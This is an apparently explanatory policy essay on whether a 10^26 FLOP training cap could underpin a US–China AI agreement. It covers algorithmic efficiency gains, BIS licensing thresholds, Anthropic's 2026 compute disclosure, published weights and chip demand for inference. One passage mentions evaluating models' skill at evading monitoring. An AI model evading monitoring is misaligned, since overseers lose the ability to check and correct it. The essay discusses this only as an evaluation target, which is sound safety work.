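Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a more capable model each year. The discussion so far has ignored this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years that never took the same test. It estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. The next table applies that rate, and the slower threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, to a model that takes exactly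 10²⁶ FLOP to train in December 2026.

| December | FLOP for the same ability, sixfold gain | H100s for a one-year run, sixfold gain | H100s for a one-year run, threefold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 530 | 1,070 |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 90 | 360 |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 | 120 |

At the sixfold rate, the computation needed halves every 4.6 months and falls by 90% in about 15 months. Even if one chip in ten failed every year, better methods could let a country's old cluster do the equivalent of 5.4 times as much training each year as the year before (0.9 × 6).

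Washington and Beijing could lower the cap to keep up, and BIS could lower its licensing threshold to match. A threshold of 25 million total processing performance, or about 1,600 H100s, would fall to about 260 H100s after one year, 44 after two and 7 after three. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so by the end of 2029 BIS would be licensing single servers. Small companies and universities all over the world buy such servers, and BIS's few officers abroad could check only a small fraction of them.

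The sixfold figure is based on the past and may not hold under an agreement. Developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, so a cap that stopped the largest ones might slow the gains. The best methods are also trade secrets, so a developer in a country outside the agreement would have to rediscover them, steal them or hire people who know them. But AI is doing more of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

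### Would a cap of 10²⁶ have stopped anyone?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credited rapid improvement in algorithms. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of the models that Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, released in 2026.

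*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such plan calls for publishing new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication would help the projects that inspectors can't see.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a similar model would still take about 10²⁶ with this year's better methods. Anthropic hasn't published the figure. If the guess is right, the cap would still have restricted the best models in 2026, but at the sixfold rate, developers could fit a model like Fable 5 well under the cap within a year.

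A lower cap would catch more models but take much more work. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Anthropic's disclosure, which came after the forecast, suggests that the second count will leave out many capable models.

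Anthropic would rather judge models by what they can do. According to Radar Digital, it proposes testing finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI systems, with outside evaluators who can see the laboratories' internal work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises similar concerns about limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. These tests might well catch dangerous models that a limit on FLOP would miss. But although a foundry can count the chips it ships, it can't test what a customer will train on them two years later. If an agreement limited abilities instead of computing power, BIS could still make outside testing a condition of a license, but it couldn't impose that condition on developers who had never needed one.

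### Weights that anyone can copy

A developer in a country outside the agreement can download a model instead of training one from scratch. Many companies, especially Chinese ones, publish their models' weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes an hour and a half. The model then runs on a single server with eight H200s.

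A license requirement for chips does not affect model downloads, because no chip crosses a border. Published weights are also outside the EAR, as published information generally is. Even if the United States and China banned new releases of powerful models, people could still copy the ones already online. Someone who stole unpublished weights could copy them just as easily.

People who download a model can also improve it with further training. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The improvement must have come largely from later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. A developer that started from a published model could skip pretraining and use its chips for this later training.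 The negotiators would have to decide whether to count only the new computation or to include what the original developer had used. If they counted only the new computation, a developer could pass the cap in steps, with a new run for each.

### Why developers still buy so many chips

Anthropic trained most of this year's models with fairly little computation, but it is buying more than ever. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and says this spending is growing fourfold each year. Anthropic is unusually good at saving computation, so it probably has a reason for buying so much.

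Part of the reason is that the FLOP count of a released model leaves out the experiments that led to it, and a developer may need many failed or partial runs before one succeeds. McCandlish says computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. A country with 3,200 H100s could use a known method to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a year, but it would have no spare chips to develop the next method. It would tend to lag behind the leading developers, and the gap would depend on how much they published.

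Companies also need chips to run finished models. Every answer takes computation, and AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, take a lot. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If a server with eight chips can handle 300 conversations at once, a company with 750 chips could serve about 28,000 people at a time. To serve 10 million, it would need about 270,000 chips, and any government would notice an order of that size.

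A limit on chips would therefore restrict a country's large-scale use of AI for much longer than it would keep a particular level of ability from spreading. How useful that is depends on the danger. A project that runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at once to build something more powerful would need a huge number of chips, so a license requirement could slow it for years. But a person who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon needs only one capable model and one server, and may already be able to download the model.
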